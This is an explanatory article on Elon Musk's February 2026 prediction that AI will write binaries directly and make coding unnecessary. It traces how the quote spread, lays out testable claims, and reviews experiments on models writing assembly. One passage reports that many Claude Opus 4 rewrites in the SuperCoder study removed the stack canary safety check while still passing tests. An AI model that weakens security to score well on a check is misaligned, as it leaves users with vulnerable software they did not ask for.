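# Elon Musk's prediction that AI will write binaries directly and make coding unnecessary by the end of 2026

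## What Musk said, when he said it, and what would count as coming true

At a staff meeting of his AI company xAI on 10 February 2026, Elon Musk predicted that AI would soon turn a request directly into a file that a computer can run, without first writing the program in a programming language. He said the file would be more efficient than anything existing tools can make, and that people would stop bothering with coding, probably by the end of the year. The prediction spread widely and changed as it did. People often describe it as a 2025 post on X, Musk's social network, but he gave the version with a deadline aloud at the xAI meeting.

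### From source code to binary

A computer's processor can run only machine code, which consists of numeric instructions for small operations such as adding two numbers or copying a value in memory. Each kind of processor has its own instructions. A binary, also called an executable, is a file of machine code and data that a computer can run. Early programmers entered these instructions one bit at a time by flipping switches on the front of the machine, as O'Reilly's *The End of Programming as We Know It* recounts. Assembly replaced the switches with a readable notation, with roughly one line for each instruction. Most programmers today write source code in languages such as C, Python or Rust, where one line can stand for many instructions and the same code can work on different kinds of processor.

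A compiler is a program that translates source code into assembly or machine code by fixed rules. The essay *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* walks through the steps. The compiler splits the text into names, numbers and operators, arranges them in a tree that mirrors the program's grammar, and checks that the pieces fit, for instance that every variable the program uses exists. It then rewrites the program in an intermediate form and improves it there. If the source code sets x to 30 and y to twice x, the compiler works out 60 itself and the finished program never does the multiplication. Finally it chooses instructions for the target chip. The same source code, compiler version and settings give the same binary each time. (Some languages, Python among them, usually run through another program called an interpreter and never become a binary of their own.)

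In Musk's proposal, a person states the result they want and the AI model outputs the machine code, with no source code or compiler in between. This is usually called direct binary generation.

### The statement of 10 February

TechBriefly and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Unveils xAI Overhaul, Lunar AI Ambitions* both put the meeting on a Tuesday night, which makes it 10 February. xAI posted a 45-minute recording on X the next day. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) put the meeting on Wednesday the 11th. Tuesday is the better date, because The New York Times reported on the meeting before xAI posted the recording.

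Musk used the meeting to present a new company structure with four main teams, including one for coding, and members of each team gave a short pitch. According to the transcript in *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026), before Musk made his prediction, one engineer told the room that AI models had recently begun to write decent code, though "you still need to review and give feedback". A colleague then made a recruiting pitch, suggesting that anyone writing a compiler should "think about whether it's still worth it", and perhaps join the coding team to automate the job instead. Musk's prediction took that suggestion further.

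Musk said AI would reach a point, "maybe even by the end of this year", where "you don't even bother doing coding, the AI just creates the binary directly". He said the AI could make "a much more efficient binary than can be done by any compiler". Users would ask for an optimized binary for a particular outcome and skip traditional coding, which he called "an intermediate step that actually will not be needed". He said this would happen "probably by the end of this year". He also expected xAI's own coding model, Grok Code, to be "state-of-the-art in two to three months".

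Musk gives the deadline twice, first with a "maybe" and less than a minute later with a "probably." He does not mention jobs or the programming profession in the passage.

The transcript needs checking against another source because it comes from a recut version of the video, uploaded on 20 February with the silences removed, and software tidied the text. It also gives one speaker's name as "Gone". NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, printed a fuller transcription of the same clip. The two match almost word for word, except that NDTV gives the second deadline as "probably by... I'd say the end of this year". The software seems to have removed this hesitation, with which the remark sounds more offhand but makes the same claims.

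A shorter version of the quote has spread more widely: "I think by the end of this year you don't even bother doing coding." Ross's *Coding Doesn't Die. It Evolves* and Machine Design's *Will AI Replace Programmers?* both quote it this way, omitting the "maybe" without marking the cut. The Times of India's *Elon Musk gives less than a year to coding as a profession* marks the missing words with an ellipsis.

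### The posts on X, and the 2025 attribution

Musk has also predicted this in writing, without giving a date. Codebots' *Will Code Itself Go Away?* quotes his X post saying that "code itself will go away in favor of just making the binary directly". Musk says the next step would be "direct, real-time pixel generation by the neural net", in which the AI model would draw each image on the screen itself, with no conventional program underneath. According to *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error*, he also endorsed a post claiming that having AI generate binaries directly is "the most energy-efficient approach to computing".

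The post about code going away dates from February 2026 or earlier. *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* says the xAI meeting happened "this month" and already quotes the line about pixels. The post's exact date is not established, nor is whether it came before or after the meeting. Even a 2025 date would not support the usual attribution, because the post sets no deadline.

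In a genuine 2025 post on a related theme, Musk told Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, that "in the fairly near future, writing software will be like being a painter". He wrote that people once needed a professional to spend days on a portrait and now take a video of themselves in seconds, though some still paint for recreation. The Hans India's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Turn Coding into a Recreational Pursuit* gives the text, and a blog digest, *Elon Musk Predicts Coding Will Become a Hobby* (2025), was covering it by 4 August 2025. The post doesn't mention binaries or compilers, and it gives no deadline more specific than "fairly near".

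No known 2025 post by Musk combines direct binary generation with a 2026 deadline. The attribution to a 2025 post is most likely a mistake. Aigazine's *Elon Musk Says AI Will Skip Coding by 2026* closely follows the February remark, including the optimized executable and the comparison with compilers, but describes late 2026 as "less than two years away". A reader would naturally take that for a forecast made in 2025. Headlines with "by 2026" in them give the same impression, since few people write that once 2026 has begun.

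### How the clip traveled

The remark resurfaced in June, four months after the meeting. On 8 June, Moadel (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk*, a piece for the financial site 24/7 Wall St., that Musk had been speaking "at a recent conference". His source was a clip that the account @Bitcoin_Teddy had shared on X. The article's headline said that coding, a top job for decades, would be dead by the end of the year. NDTV also placed the remark at a conference. Allwork.Space's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Coding Obsolete* (2026), published on 9 June, correctly named the xAI meeting but still reported the remark as news.

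The old clip probably resurfaced when it did partly because Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, had just published figures showing that Claude wrote most of the code the company was adding to its own software. Both Moadel and Allwork.Space linked the clip to those figures.

Some coverage then extended the prediction from coding to the profession. On 11 June, dev.ua's *Musk predicts that programming as a profession will die* cited NDTV, which had written only of "traditional coding". The Times of India also said Musk had predicted the end of "coding as a profession". Ross quotes an X post that went further: "The entire profession collapses into a thought."

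The most embellished version came from an X user called Dustin on 10 July, and *Intention Becomes Execution* (Huffman, 2026) reproduces it in full. Dustin wrote that Musk had "just told the highest-paid profession on earth it was never a skill". Musk did not say that in February, and there is no record of him saying it at any other time. Dustin also presented the prediction as already true, writing that AI "writes machine code directly". Huffman, a software engineer, asked xAI's chatbot Grok about it, and Grok replied, "Unlikely in the dramatic form described."

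Machine Design, a magazine for mechanical engineers, quoted another of Dustin's captions that month and told its readers that Musk had "recently" dropped a bombshell. On 19 July the Russian radio station Govorit Moskva also presented the prediction as new, in *Илон Маск предсказал смерть программирования к концу этого года* ("Elon Musk predicted the death of programming by the end of this year"). All these reports trace back to a single answer Musk gave in February, although the headlines could suggest that he renewed the forecast every few weeks.

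### What Musk said later

Musk's own later statements are vaguer about time. On 16 June he posted that AI would reach "Stockfish-level coding and generalized computer use". Stockfish is a free chess program that no human player can match. Basenor's *Musk Predicts AI Will Hit Stockfish-Level Coding by End of 2026* (2026) added a year-end deadline and a passage about binaries, but the post itself seems to have had neither, and both appear to come from reports of his earlier remarks. The post predicts a level of skill, and an AI could outclass every human programmer while still writing ordinary source code.

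Musk returned to direct binary generation on 3 August. The newsletter *Welcome to August 4, 2026* (2026) quotes him in English as writing, "Source code is on the verge of becoming like assembly." Sina Finance's *马斯克：源代码即将变得和汇编语言一样* (2026), a news flash stamped 23:44 Beijing time that day, adds a second sentence in Chinese, which says the next step will be to abandon source code altogether and have AI generate efficient binaries directly. GRYOnline.pl's Polish headline, *„Pozbyć się kodu źródłowego” to według Elona Muska kolejny krok AI*, also describes getting rid of source code as AI's next step.

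This repeats the February idea without the deadline. It may also be a partial retreat. Programmers still have assembly but rarely look at it. If source code was only "on the verge" of being treated the same way in August, and would disappear in the step after that, then Musk was placing direct binary generation beyond a stage that AI had not yet reached, with less than five months left in the year. But he did not say he had changed his mind about the date, and "next step" could still mean December.

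At the end of the month, Musk made a different prediction, with a new deadline. Replying to Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the web-hosting company Vercel, he said AI would do anything purely digital, as opposed to "shaping atoms", at a superhuman level. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of 2027. The article links to two of Musk's posts, and the long number in each post's address encodes the time of posting. Dividing that number by 4,194,304, dropping the fraction and adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970. By this calculation, Musk posted at 01:50 and 01:54 UTC on 31 August 2026, which was still the evening of 30 August in the United States.

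The list of occupations in that article, which starts with coding, comes from someone else's summary of the exchange, but "anything digital" includes coding anyway. Superhuman coding by the end of 2027 is consistent with AI writing binaries by the end of 2026, but also with source code surviving for decades. The reply neither repeats nor formally changes the end-of-2026 deadline from February.

### Four claims and their tests

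The February statement makes several claims, and some could easily come true without the others, so a single verdict would leave out most of what is interesting. "Probably" means only that the odds are better than even. We can check whether a predicted event happened, but one miss would not show that the odds were wrong.

1. AI produces binaries directly. The test is whether, by 31 December 2026, people can describe a program in ordinary language and get a working executable with no source code and no compiler anywhere along the way. A coding agent (an AI model that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with tools) does not pass by writing source code out of sight, compiling it and handing over the result. A model that writes assembly is a near miss, since it has skipped the compiler but still produces text that a person can read. One tiny working program would show that the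 feat is possible. Musk was describing the normal way to get software, so a full pass needs software of a normal size, in regular use.

2. These binaries are more efficient than any compiler's. Here the test is a race on the same processor between the AI's binary and the best that leading compilers can produce at their strongest settings. Both programs must give the same results, because a fast program with wrong answers has won nothing. Musk did not say whether he meant speed, memory or energy, so any of them is fair if the comparison names it in advance. His wording is also slippery in a second way. An AI that "can" beat every compiler might do so on one short routine, which is a low bar, or across ordinary programs, which is a very high one. The sentence has no date of its own, and the end of 2026 is the natural time to judge it.

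3. People no longer bother with coding. This is a claim about behavior, and the evidence is what programmers and software companies do at the end of the year: whether they still write source code, read it, store it and make their changes in it. It is tempting to count AI-written source code as a success. On a loose reading it is one, since the human has stopped typing. But Musk's reason was that coding is an intermediate step that will not be needed, and a company whose AI writes all its source code still has the intermediate step. The strict reading therefore requires source code itself to fall out of use. Employment figures test neither reading.

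4. Grok's coding model is state of the art within two to three months. Counting from the meeting, that window runs from 10 April to 10 May 2026. The test is whether a Grok coding model available in that window led or tied its best publicly available rivals on coding tests run by someone other than xAI. This claim came due long before the others, and it is the only one of the four whose outcome depended largely on Musk's own company.

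## The arguments for and against skipping source code

People can write programs by hand without a compiler. In the comments on Kobaidze's *Can AI Generate Binary Directly?* (2026), a reader called Jon Randy describes doing this as a child on a ZX Spectrum, a 1980s home computer. He worked out the bytes on paper and entered them directly into memory. This worked for short programs, but he says it would quickly become untenable for larger ones. The argument over Musk's proposal is mostly about whether an AI should also skip the compiler.

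### Four bytes that add two numbers

In C, a function that adds two whole numbers fits on one line:

`int add(int a, int b) { return a + b; }`

For a Linux PC with an x86-64 processor, the kind Intel and AMD make, a compiler can turn that line into four bytes, which are 8D 04 37 C3 in hexadecimal (base-16 notation). The function keeps its numbers in registers, which are small storage slots inside the processor. On Linux, the first number arrives in RDI and the second in RSI, and the function returns the answer in EAX.

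| Byte | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 8D | Add up the parts of a memory address and keep the total (compilers borrow this instruction for ordinary addition) |
| 04 | Put the total in EAX; the next byte names the parts |
| 37 | The parts are the contents of RDI and RSI |
| C3 | Go back to the code that called the function |

The byte 37 is 00 110 111 in binary. The leading 00 means that neither number is multiplied first, 110 is the code for RSI, and 111 is the code for RDI. Changing one bit turns 110 into 111 and the byte into 3F, which makes the function add the first number to itself. It still returns 4 for 2+2, so it passes that test, but it also returns 4 for 2+3.

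The same mistake in C would read `a + a`. A reviewer would probably spot it, and a compiler with extra warnings enabled would report that the function never uses `b`. There is no such warning with the four bytes. *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* argues that a tiny error in a binary produces a crash, a security hole or silently corrupted memory rather than a slightly wrong answer. It can do any of those, but here it does produce a slightly wrong answer, which may be harder to notice than a crash.

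Better tests would catch this fault at once, because it stays hidden only when the two numbers are equal. A fault that affects only one pair of numbers is much harder to find. There are about 18 quintillion pairs of 32-bit integers, and testing them all at a billion per second would take roughly 585 years.

The same line of C also works on systems that need different bytes. An ARM processor, the kind in most phones and recent Macs, needs 00 00 01 0B C0 03 5F D6. The same PC running Windows needs 8D 04 11 C3, because Windows passes the two numbers in different registers.

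### The case for letting AI write the binary

No compiler can guarantee the fastest possible program. To do so, it would have to recognize every program that runs forever without doing anything, and Alan Turing's 1936 work rules out a general method for that. The same limit applies to AI, but it leaves plenty of room to improve on today's compilers, which often miss speedups for more ordinary reasons.

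*Many can write faster asm than the compiler, yet don't. Why?* gives an example of hand-written assembly ("asm") running faster than a compiler's output. A program stores five million numbers in a hash table, which scatters entries around memory according to a formula, then looks each one up and adds it to a total. The compiled program jumps around memory to do this. A programmer who knows that the empty slots contain zeros can instead start at one end of the table and add everything. The hand-written version ran about 14 times faster. The compiler had to keep the original order because computers round as they add decimals, so a new order can change the total slightly.

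A commenter pointed out that the same trick works in C, and the author agreed. So the speedup came from knowing what the program was for. An AI that has the user's request may know that too, but it can use the knowledge while writing C. Some researchers already work this way with VecTrans, a 2025 system described in the *Category Error* essay. It has a language model rewrite source code into patterns that a compiler can optimize better, for an average speedup of 1.77 times.

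A broader argument for skipping source code is that processors don't need tidy structure or sensible names. Huntley (2026), in *software doesn't need to be readable anymore. it needs to be explainable*, observes that people designed the last forty years of computing around a human reader, writer or operator, and argues that software now only has to be explainable to a person. This is a weaker claim than Musk's, because software could still have source code that an AI explains and no person ever opens.

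Nir Shavit, a computer science professor at MIT, makes the strongest prediction in MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (October 2026): AI models that train to optimize, and not just to imitate, would discover shortcuts that "work well and read terribly". AI models learned from code that people wrote, so their code looks like human code. Chess and Go programs also began by imitating people, Shavit argues, but then played millions of games against themselves and found moves that even grandmasters struggle to explain. If AI models did the same with code, programs would become "algorithmic objects", which people test from the outside, much as physicists probe nature.

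Shavit responds to concerns about correctness by arguing that AI tools will do the checking and that people already take software on trust. For example, a manager gives someone a task, relies on an estimate of that person's skill, and asks for a fix if the result breaks. Shavit also argues that comments and readable structure would no longer be worth the effort, because the AI that wrote a program would always be available to analyze or change it.

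The chess comparison works well for speed, which a computer can measure as easily as it can tell who won a game. It is weaker for correctness, because the rules of chess settle every result, while a test suite covers only the cases someone thought to include. Training that rewarded a fast program for passing a test of 2+2 would reward the faulty function above. Chess programs also still play legal moves that anyone can write down in the usual notation. By analogy, AI could write very strange code that is still valid C. Shavit predicts the end of readable code but never mentions binaries or compilers, so the essay supports only part of Musk's forecast.

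### Would it save energy?

The claim about energy efficiency that Musk endorsed conflates the energy needed to make a program with the energy needed to run it. Generating a binary directly almost certainly takes more energy than producing it through source code. The *Category Error* essay cites measurements of about 4 joules per output token (a short chunk of text or data) for Llama 65B, now an old model, and estimates that a modest binary could need millions of tokens. A compiler turns source code into a binary in a fraction of a second on an ordinary processor.

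That comparison is a little unfair, because a compiler needs source code and an AI would use tokens to write that too. A fairer comparison counts only the extra energy needed to generate a binary instead of source code. Dividing that by the energy the AI's binary saves on each run gives the number of runs needed to break even.

Suppose generating the binary takes a million extra tokens at 4 joules each, or about 1.1 kilowatt-hours in total. If the binary cuts a server's power use by 10 watts, it saves that much energy in under five days, or in less than seven minutes across a thousand servers. A script that someone runs once will never save that much. The calculation also assumes that the AI gets the binary right the first time, and every update uses more energy.

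Generating binaries directly could save energy for heavily used programs, but only if the binary uses less energy than one the same AI could produce by writing good source code and compiling it. Musk's further idea of generating pixels in real time would lose even this advantage, because the model would have to run the whole time the program was in use.

### Cost, repeatability and proof

Glauber Costa, the founder of the database company Turso and a longtime Linux kernel contributor, objects on economic grounds. In a post quoted in the *Category Error* essay, he argues that compiling is a solved problem that uses only processor time, which is cheaper than tokens. *Category Error* estimates that compiling the whole Linux kernel costs less than a dollar. It lists Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, at $25 per million output tokens, so a binary of two million tokens would cost $50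 per attempt. Token prices may fall a lot, but compiling already costs almost nothing.

Compilers are also repeatable, while a model can answer the same request with a different program each time. Developers can largely address this by switching off most of the model's randomness and saving a binary once they have a good one. Small changes to the request are harder to manage. With a compiler, fixed rules govern how an edit to the source code affects the binary, but a model might alter something that nobody mentioned.

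The best reply is to check the model's output instead of trusting it. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 159 studies of language models and compilers, describes systems in which a model rewrites code, an automatic checker looks for errors, and the model repairs whatever fails. One such checker, Alive2, tests whether code behaves the same way after a compiler has transformed it. For the addition function, a checker of this kind could use logic to check all 18 quintillion cases without trying them one by one.

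But proving equivalence requires something to compare the binary with. For addition, `a + b` is enough, but for a photo-sharing app, the only full description of what the program should do is usually its source code. Developers could instead write a formal specification in precise notation, but they would then have to maintain another readable text that does much the same job. This seems to me the hardest objection for Musk's version to overcome, because the more carefully anyone checks the binary, the more they need something like source code to check it against.

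Costa also argues that if AI became better at compiling than today's compilers, "it would write a compiler and from that moment on, use that". Zhang and colleagues describe the same approach, in which the model writes a program that transforms code, and people can inspect, verify and reuse that program. But they say successful examples for core compiler work are still scarce. A reusable compiler couldn't include every trick that suits only one program, like the one with the hash table, but an AI can put those tricks in the source code.

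### Training data

Models are trained on far more source code than machine code. Zhang and colleagues note that the low-level code used inside compilers can be so scarce in a general model's training data that developers have to train the model further on a specialized collection. *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler* (2025) reported low success rates when models translated source code into assembly, though better prompts, larger models and step-by-step reasoning improved the results significantly.

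Anyone can fix this shortage by compiling public source code for several processors at several settings to get as many matched examples of source and binary as they like. But those examples teach a model to imitate compilers. To outperform compilers, it would need training that tests its output for speed and correctness, which is close to what Shavit has in mind.

### Reviewing, changing and porting

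Programmers keep source code partly so that they can change it. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes, shows which lines differ between two versions and who edited them. In a binary, adding one instruction can move everything after it and change the addresses that point to the moved code, so a small edit can look like a large one. Coding agents also benefit from source code because they can edit a few lines and use the compiler's error messages to work out what to fix.

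In reply to the portability objection, a reader commenting on Slashdot's *Will AI Force Source Code to Evolve* suggests asking the AI for one version for x86 and another for ARM. That could work, but each version could have its own faults, and developers would have to test and repair each one separately. With shared source code, they can usually fix a fault once and recompile.

Security auditors face a similar problem, since they can't easily read a binary. GRYOnline.pl reported that people reacting to Musk's plan feared losing the knowledge of how programs work, and with it any control over AI. AI may help, because models can already turn some binaries back into readable code. *C-ing Clearly* (2025) describes a method that uses C code to help models explain low-level code, although its results cover only x86-64.

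Still, an auditor with a perfect explanation of a binary would know what the program does, but not whether its maker intended it. If a function meant to add two numbers were written as 8D 04 3F C3, an AI reading those bytes would correctly report that it doubles the first number, but could not tell from them that this was a mistake.

### Is source code becoming like assembly?

Musk's August comparison has some historical support. When Grace Hopper built an early compiler in 1952, skeptics told her that computers could only do arithmetic, not write programs. They were wrong, and most programmers eventually stopped writing assembly.

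Programmers stopped writing assembly by hand even though compilers didn't always do it better. *Many can write faster asm than the compiler, yet don't. Why?* argues that hand-written assembly is awkward to combine with a compiler's output and rarely worth the effort. If that is right, people could give up writing source code well before AI beats them at every part of it. But one commenter sees an important difference between compilers and AI: people seldom read what a compiler produces, but most at least claim to proofread code from an AI. They can leave a compiler's output unread because compilers follow fixed rules and have proved reliable over decades.

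Assembly is still in use. GCC, a widely used C compiler, writes it out as text before another tool turns it into machine code. Clang, another C compiler, normally skips the text but can print it on request. Clang's shortcut slightly supports Musk's prediction, since it shows that a step can be dropped once nobody needs to read its output. But Clang still starts from source code. The history of assembly is therefore much better evidence that people will stop writing source code, and perhaps stop reading it, than that source code will disappear.

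When programmers gave up assembly, they had source code to keep and edit instead. Under Musk's plan, they would have a request in ordinary language, which leaves a lot undecided. "Add these two numbers" leaves open what should happen when the total is too large for 32 bits. The four-byte function returns minus 294,967,296 for two billion plus two billion. C leaves that case undefined, but in Rust a programmer can write down whether the total should wrap around like this or count as an error, and the next person to work on the program can find that decision and change it.

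## Experiments in which AI models write assembly or machine code

AI models have written assembly that runs faster than a leading compiler's output, but mostly for short programs and when they started from that output. There seems to be no published test of Musk's full proposal, in which a model turns a plain-language request into a working binary. The nearest experiments stop at assembly, which an assembler and a linker must still turn into a binary.

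An assembler translates assembly into machine code. A linker then joins that code to the libraries it uses and writes a file the computer can run. A model writing binaries directly would have to do this work itself and keep every address correct as the code changed. It would also lose the assembler's check for instructions that don't exist, so the processor would try to run whatever bytes the model wrote.

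### Speeding up a compiler's output

The closest test of Musk's efficiency claim is *SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in superoptimization, which means searching for a faster program that behaves exactly like a given one. Earlier superoptimizers mostly handled loop-free fragments of 2 to 15 instructions. *SuperCoder* tested language models on whole programs, though still small ones.

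The dataset consisted of 8,072 assembly programs, produced by compiling C programs from a collection of programming-contest entries with GCC at -O3, its highest standard optimization level. The assembly programs averaged 130 lines, and the C originals about 22. Of these programs, 7,872 were used for training and 200 for evaluation. For each program, the model received the C source and GCC's assembly and had to return faster assembly. It did not see the roughly nine tests for each program.

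The team trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, by trial and error. Each output scored zero if it failed to assemble or failed any test. Otherwise it scored its speedup, so halving the running time scored 2. Giving partial credit for passing some tests produced a model that wrote slower code.

Before training, 61.4% of the model's outputs passed every test, and the average speedup over GCC was 1.10×. After training, the model, now called SuperCoder, reached 95.0% and 1.46×. Claude Opus 4, the best of the 23 existing models, scored 51.5% and 1.43×. Generating eight versions of each program with SuperCoder and keeping the fastest correct one raised the average speedup to 1.93×.

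In one example, a function counts the 1s in a number's binary form. GCC's version looped through the bits one at a time. Claude Opus 4 replaced the loop with `popcnt`, a single instruction that does the whole count. GCC doesn't use `popcnt` by default because the earliest 64-bit x86 processors lack it. Enabling it might not have helped here, since GCC would still have had to detect that the loop was counting 1s. But GCC can optimize further than it does with -O3 alone if the programmer also specifies the exact processor to target.

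Roughly a quarter of the Claude Opus 4 rewrites that Wei and colleagues analyzed also dropped a safety check called the stack canary, a value that a program checks to detect certain memory overflows. Those programs passed the same tests but were easier to attack. GCC also has a setting that leaves the check out. The team could not easily determine how much each kind of change contributed to the speedups.

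### How failures affect the average

The team counted a program as correct if it passed the tests. The tests were thorough, running 96.2% of a program's lines on average, but passing them doesn't guarantee that a program is correct. The team relied on tests because existing tools for proving that two assembly programs are equivalent couldn't handle the loops and branches in these programs.

When an output failed a test or ran slower than GCC's version, the team recorded a speedup of 1, reasoning that a user could use GCC's version instead.

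Suppose two programs compiled with GCC each take 10 seconds to run. A model cuts the first to 5 seconds, a speedup of 2×, but its version of the second gives wrong answers. The failed version counts as a speedup of 1×, so the model's average is 1.5×. Another model that correctly cut both programs to about 6.7 seconds would get the same average.

Because failures count as 1, dividing a model's average gain by its pass rate gives a rough speedup for the programs that passed:

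| Model | Passed every test | Reported average speedup | Estimated average for passing programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperCoder | 95.0% | 1.46× | 1.48× |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.5% | 1.43× | 1.83× |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.0% | 1.30× | 1.81× |
| GPT-5 | 6.0% | 1.13× | 3.2× |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B before training | 61.4% | 1.10× | 1.16× |

GPT-5's estimate is based on only 12 programs. Claude Opus 4's working versions were faster on average than SuperCoder's, but the programs it got working may have been the ones with the most room for improvement. SuperCoder had the better overall result because it failed far less often.

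The reported averages therefore assume that the user can fall back on a compiler's output when the model's code fails. Without that fallback, almost half of Claude Opus 4's attempts would have left the user with a program that didn't work. The experiment shows that AI can beat a widely used compiler on some short programs, which meets the low bar for Musk's efficiency claim. It provides little evidence about large programs, and it can't support his claim that AI will write binaries directly, because the model started with source code and a compiler's output.

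### Taking the compiler's assembly away

Wei and colleagues also gave the models only the C source. None of the programs SuperCoder then produced would assemble, and the Claude models did much worse too. The team concluded that current models could improve on a compiler's output but could not replace the compiler. SuperCoder's failure probably exaggerates the difficulty of the task, because its training had always included GCC's assembly.

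*Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler* tested models on this task in more detail with CompilerEval, a benchmark of 20 short C routines for jobs such as multiplying matrices, rotating images and filtering audio. The models had to translate each routine into assembly, and a template supplied the rest of the program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models in the main comparison, succeeded in 27.85% of attempts on x86, 35.02% on ARM and 32.30% on RISC-V, an open processor design.

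About 88% of the errors across the four models prevented the program from building. Many involved invalid instructions or registers. A coding agent today could use the error messages to fix many of these build errors. Hints about common errors raised the success rate by only 2.32 percentage points on average, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a success rate 5 points higher than GPT-4o's.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, and today's models are much better at programming, so these low scores are poor evidence about what a model could do in December 2026.

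### Starting from a plain-language request

The closest thing to a test of direct binary generation is *ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026). It uses five puzzle video games in which players program imaginary machines, each with its own small set of instructions. A model receives a manual for the machine and a task in ordinary language, with no source code to translate. It gets five attempts, with feedback after each failure.

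One of the machines has a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result is zero or less. The model has to build every other operation from that instruction, including addition. In another game, the program is stored in the same 256 memory cells as the picture it has to draw, so its instructions show up as colored pixels.

The best model, Gemma-4 31B, solved 56 of the 92 tasks. Nine of the 14 models solved fewer than a quarter, and none solved any of the picture tasks. On the single-instruction machine, about 89% of first attempts weren't valid programs. Feedback helped a lot in some cases. Phi-4-Reasoning, for example, went from one solved task on its first attempts to 24 after retries.

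The researchers had GPT-5.5 grade the models' plans separately from their programs, and the plans usually scored higher. On the single-instruction machine, the plans averaged 1.71 out of 3 and the programs averaged 0.77. The models often produced reasonable plans but couldn't express them in unfamiliar instructions.

The design resembles Musk's proposal because it skips ordinary source code. But the models wrote text, which each game's software then translated, and the programs were puzzle solutions, not useful applications. The test also left out the strongest models, since all 14 were open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Writing code for real processors could be easier in one respect, because models are trained on far more x86 and ARM assembly than code for these games. Pola and colleagues observe that earlier work on low-level code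 mostly involved translating existing programs or evolving programs to fight each other.

### From one processor's binary to another's

A model can also translate an existing binary to run on a different type of processor without seeing the source code. This is useful when a company has lost the source code for an old x86 program and wants to run it on an ARM machine. *No More Translation at Runtime* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with GPT-4 and proves small pieces of the translation correct.

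The system first turns the binary back into x86 assembly and cuts it into snippets, most of them a single instruction long. GPT-4 explains each snippet and then writes an ARM version. A checker treats the starting values as unknowns, as in algebra, and tries to prove that the two versions give the same results for every input. If the proof fails, the system sends the problem to GPT-4, which tries again, up to five times. The system saves each proven translation as a rule with blanks for the registers and numbers, so it can reuse the rule without calling GPT-4 again. Finally, it joins the translated snippets.

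The researchers collected 3,149 rules for less than $130 and wrote another 68 by hand where GPT-4 failed. They tested the system on 23 programs, including the compression tools bzip2 and xz. On their main test machine, the translated programs took 3% to 86% longer to run than versions compiled for ARM from the original source. They still ran much faster than under QEMU, a widely used program that translates code as it runs.

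The checker can compare each translation with the original binary, but the proofs cover only the snippets. Joining the snippets involves further assumptions, for example about how programs pass values to libraries, and the team checked the complete programs only with tests. The system also handles only single-threaded C programs and does not support some floating-point instructions.

This is some evidence that AI can help produce a binary without seeing source code, although a compiler made the original and the output is still assembly. It also suggests that a model need not write every binary from scratch, because as the collection of rules grows, the system needs GPT-4 less and works more like a conventional compiler.

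### Where the speed comes from

Even if AI can make programs faster, it shouldn't necessarily do so in assembly. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues, April 2026) compares rewriting programs as C source, in the compiler's intermediate form, and as assembly. Its system, ACCLAIM, lets a model work at any of these levels and call parts of the Clang compiler between rewrites. Another AI agent writes tests for the results.

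On 100 contest programs, ACCLAIM averaged a 1.25× speedup over Clang at -O3. Nearly all of the speedup came from rewriting the C source, which contributed 1.222×, compared with 1.012× from changes to the intermediate form and 1.010× from changes to the assembly. A version that could change only assembly averaged a 1.03× speedup, while one that could change only C averaged 1.18×.

One program raises ACCLAIM's average speedup considerably. ACCLAIM made this path-finding program 1,384 times faster, partly by requesting memory for a whole grid at once instead of row by row. The average is a geometric mean, the hundredth root of the product of all 100 speedups. Without that program, it falls to about 1.16×, slightly below the average for the version that changed only C. Working at several levels may therefore offer only a small advantage, but source code still has an advantage over assembly.

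This test used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already old by April 2026. The same model averaged a 1.22× speedup on assembly in the SuperCoder experiment, compared with 1.03× here, but the two teams used different compilers, processors, programs and ways of averaging. The gap is a reason not to treat either figure as a general measure of how much AI can improve on compilers.

Models can also control particular processor instructions while still writing source code. C++ has functions, called intrinsics, that correspond closely to individual instructions. *CodegenBench* (Li, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) asked nine models to write C++ for 106 standard linear-algebra routines and encouraged them to use intrinsics. Ordinary compilers then built the programs.

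On x86, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct routine on 74% of first attempts, and 52% of those ran faster than OpenBLAS, a library that experts have tuned by hand. About 38% of attempts were therefore both correct and faster. On Huawei's ARM-based Kunpeng processors, 76% were correct, but only 32% of those ran faster than the tuned library there. Some correct routines were more than 10 times slower than the library's.

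The researchers also set 20 specialized tasks for Sunway, a Chinese supercomputer with little public example code. Claude Opus 4.7 got only 48% right on its first attempts. Of those correct solutions, 90% counted as faster, but they were compared with plain, unoptimized code, a much weaker baseline than in the other tasks.

Li and colleagues show that a model can sometimes beat expert code when a compiler does the final translation. They don't test direct binary generation, and their results don't show AI replacing a compiler. When DeepSeek V4 Pro called an intrinsic that doesn't exist, the program failed to compile.

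### AI that improves compilers

Any improvement to a compiler makes Musk's efficiency claim harder to fulfil, and AI can now make some of those improvements. In July 2026, Xu, Zhou and colleagues tested this on LLVM, the compiler toolkit behind Clang, in *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* They gave coding agents 19 real cases in which LLVM had missed a chance to simplify code, and compared the agents' fixes with human developers' fixes.

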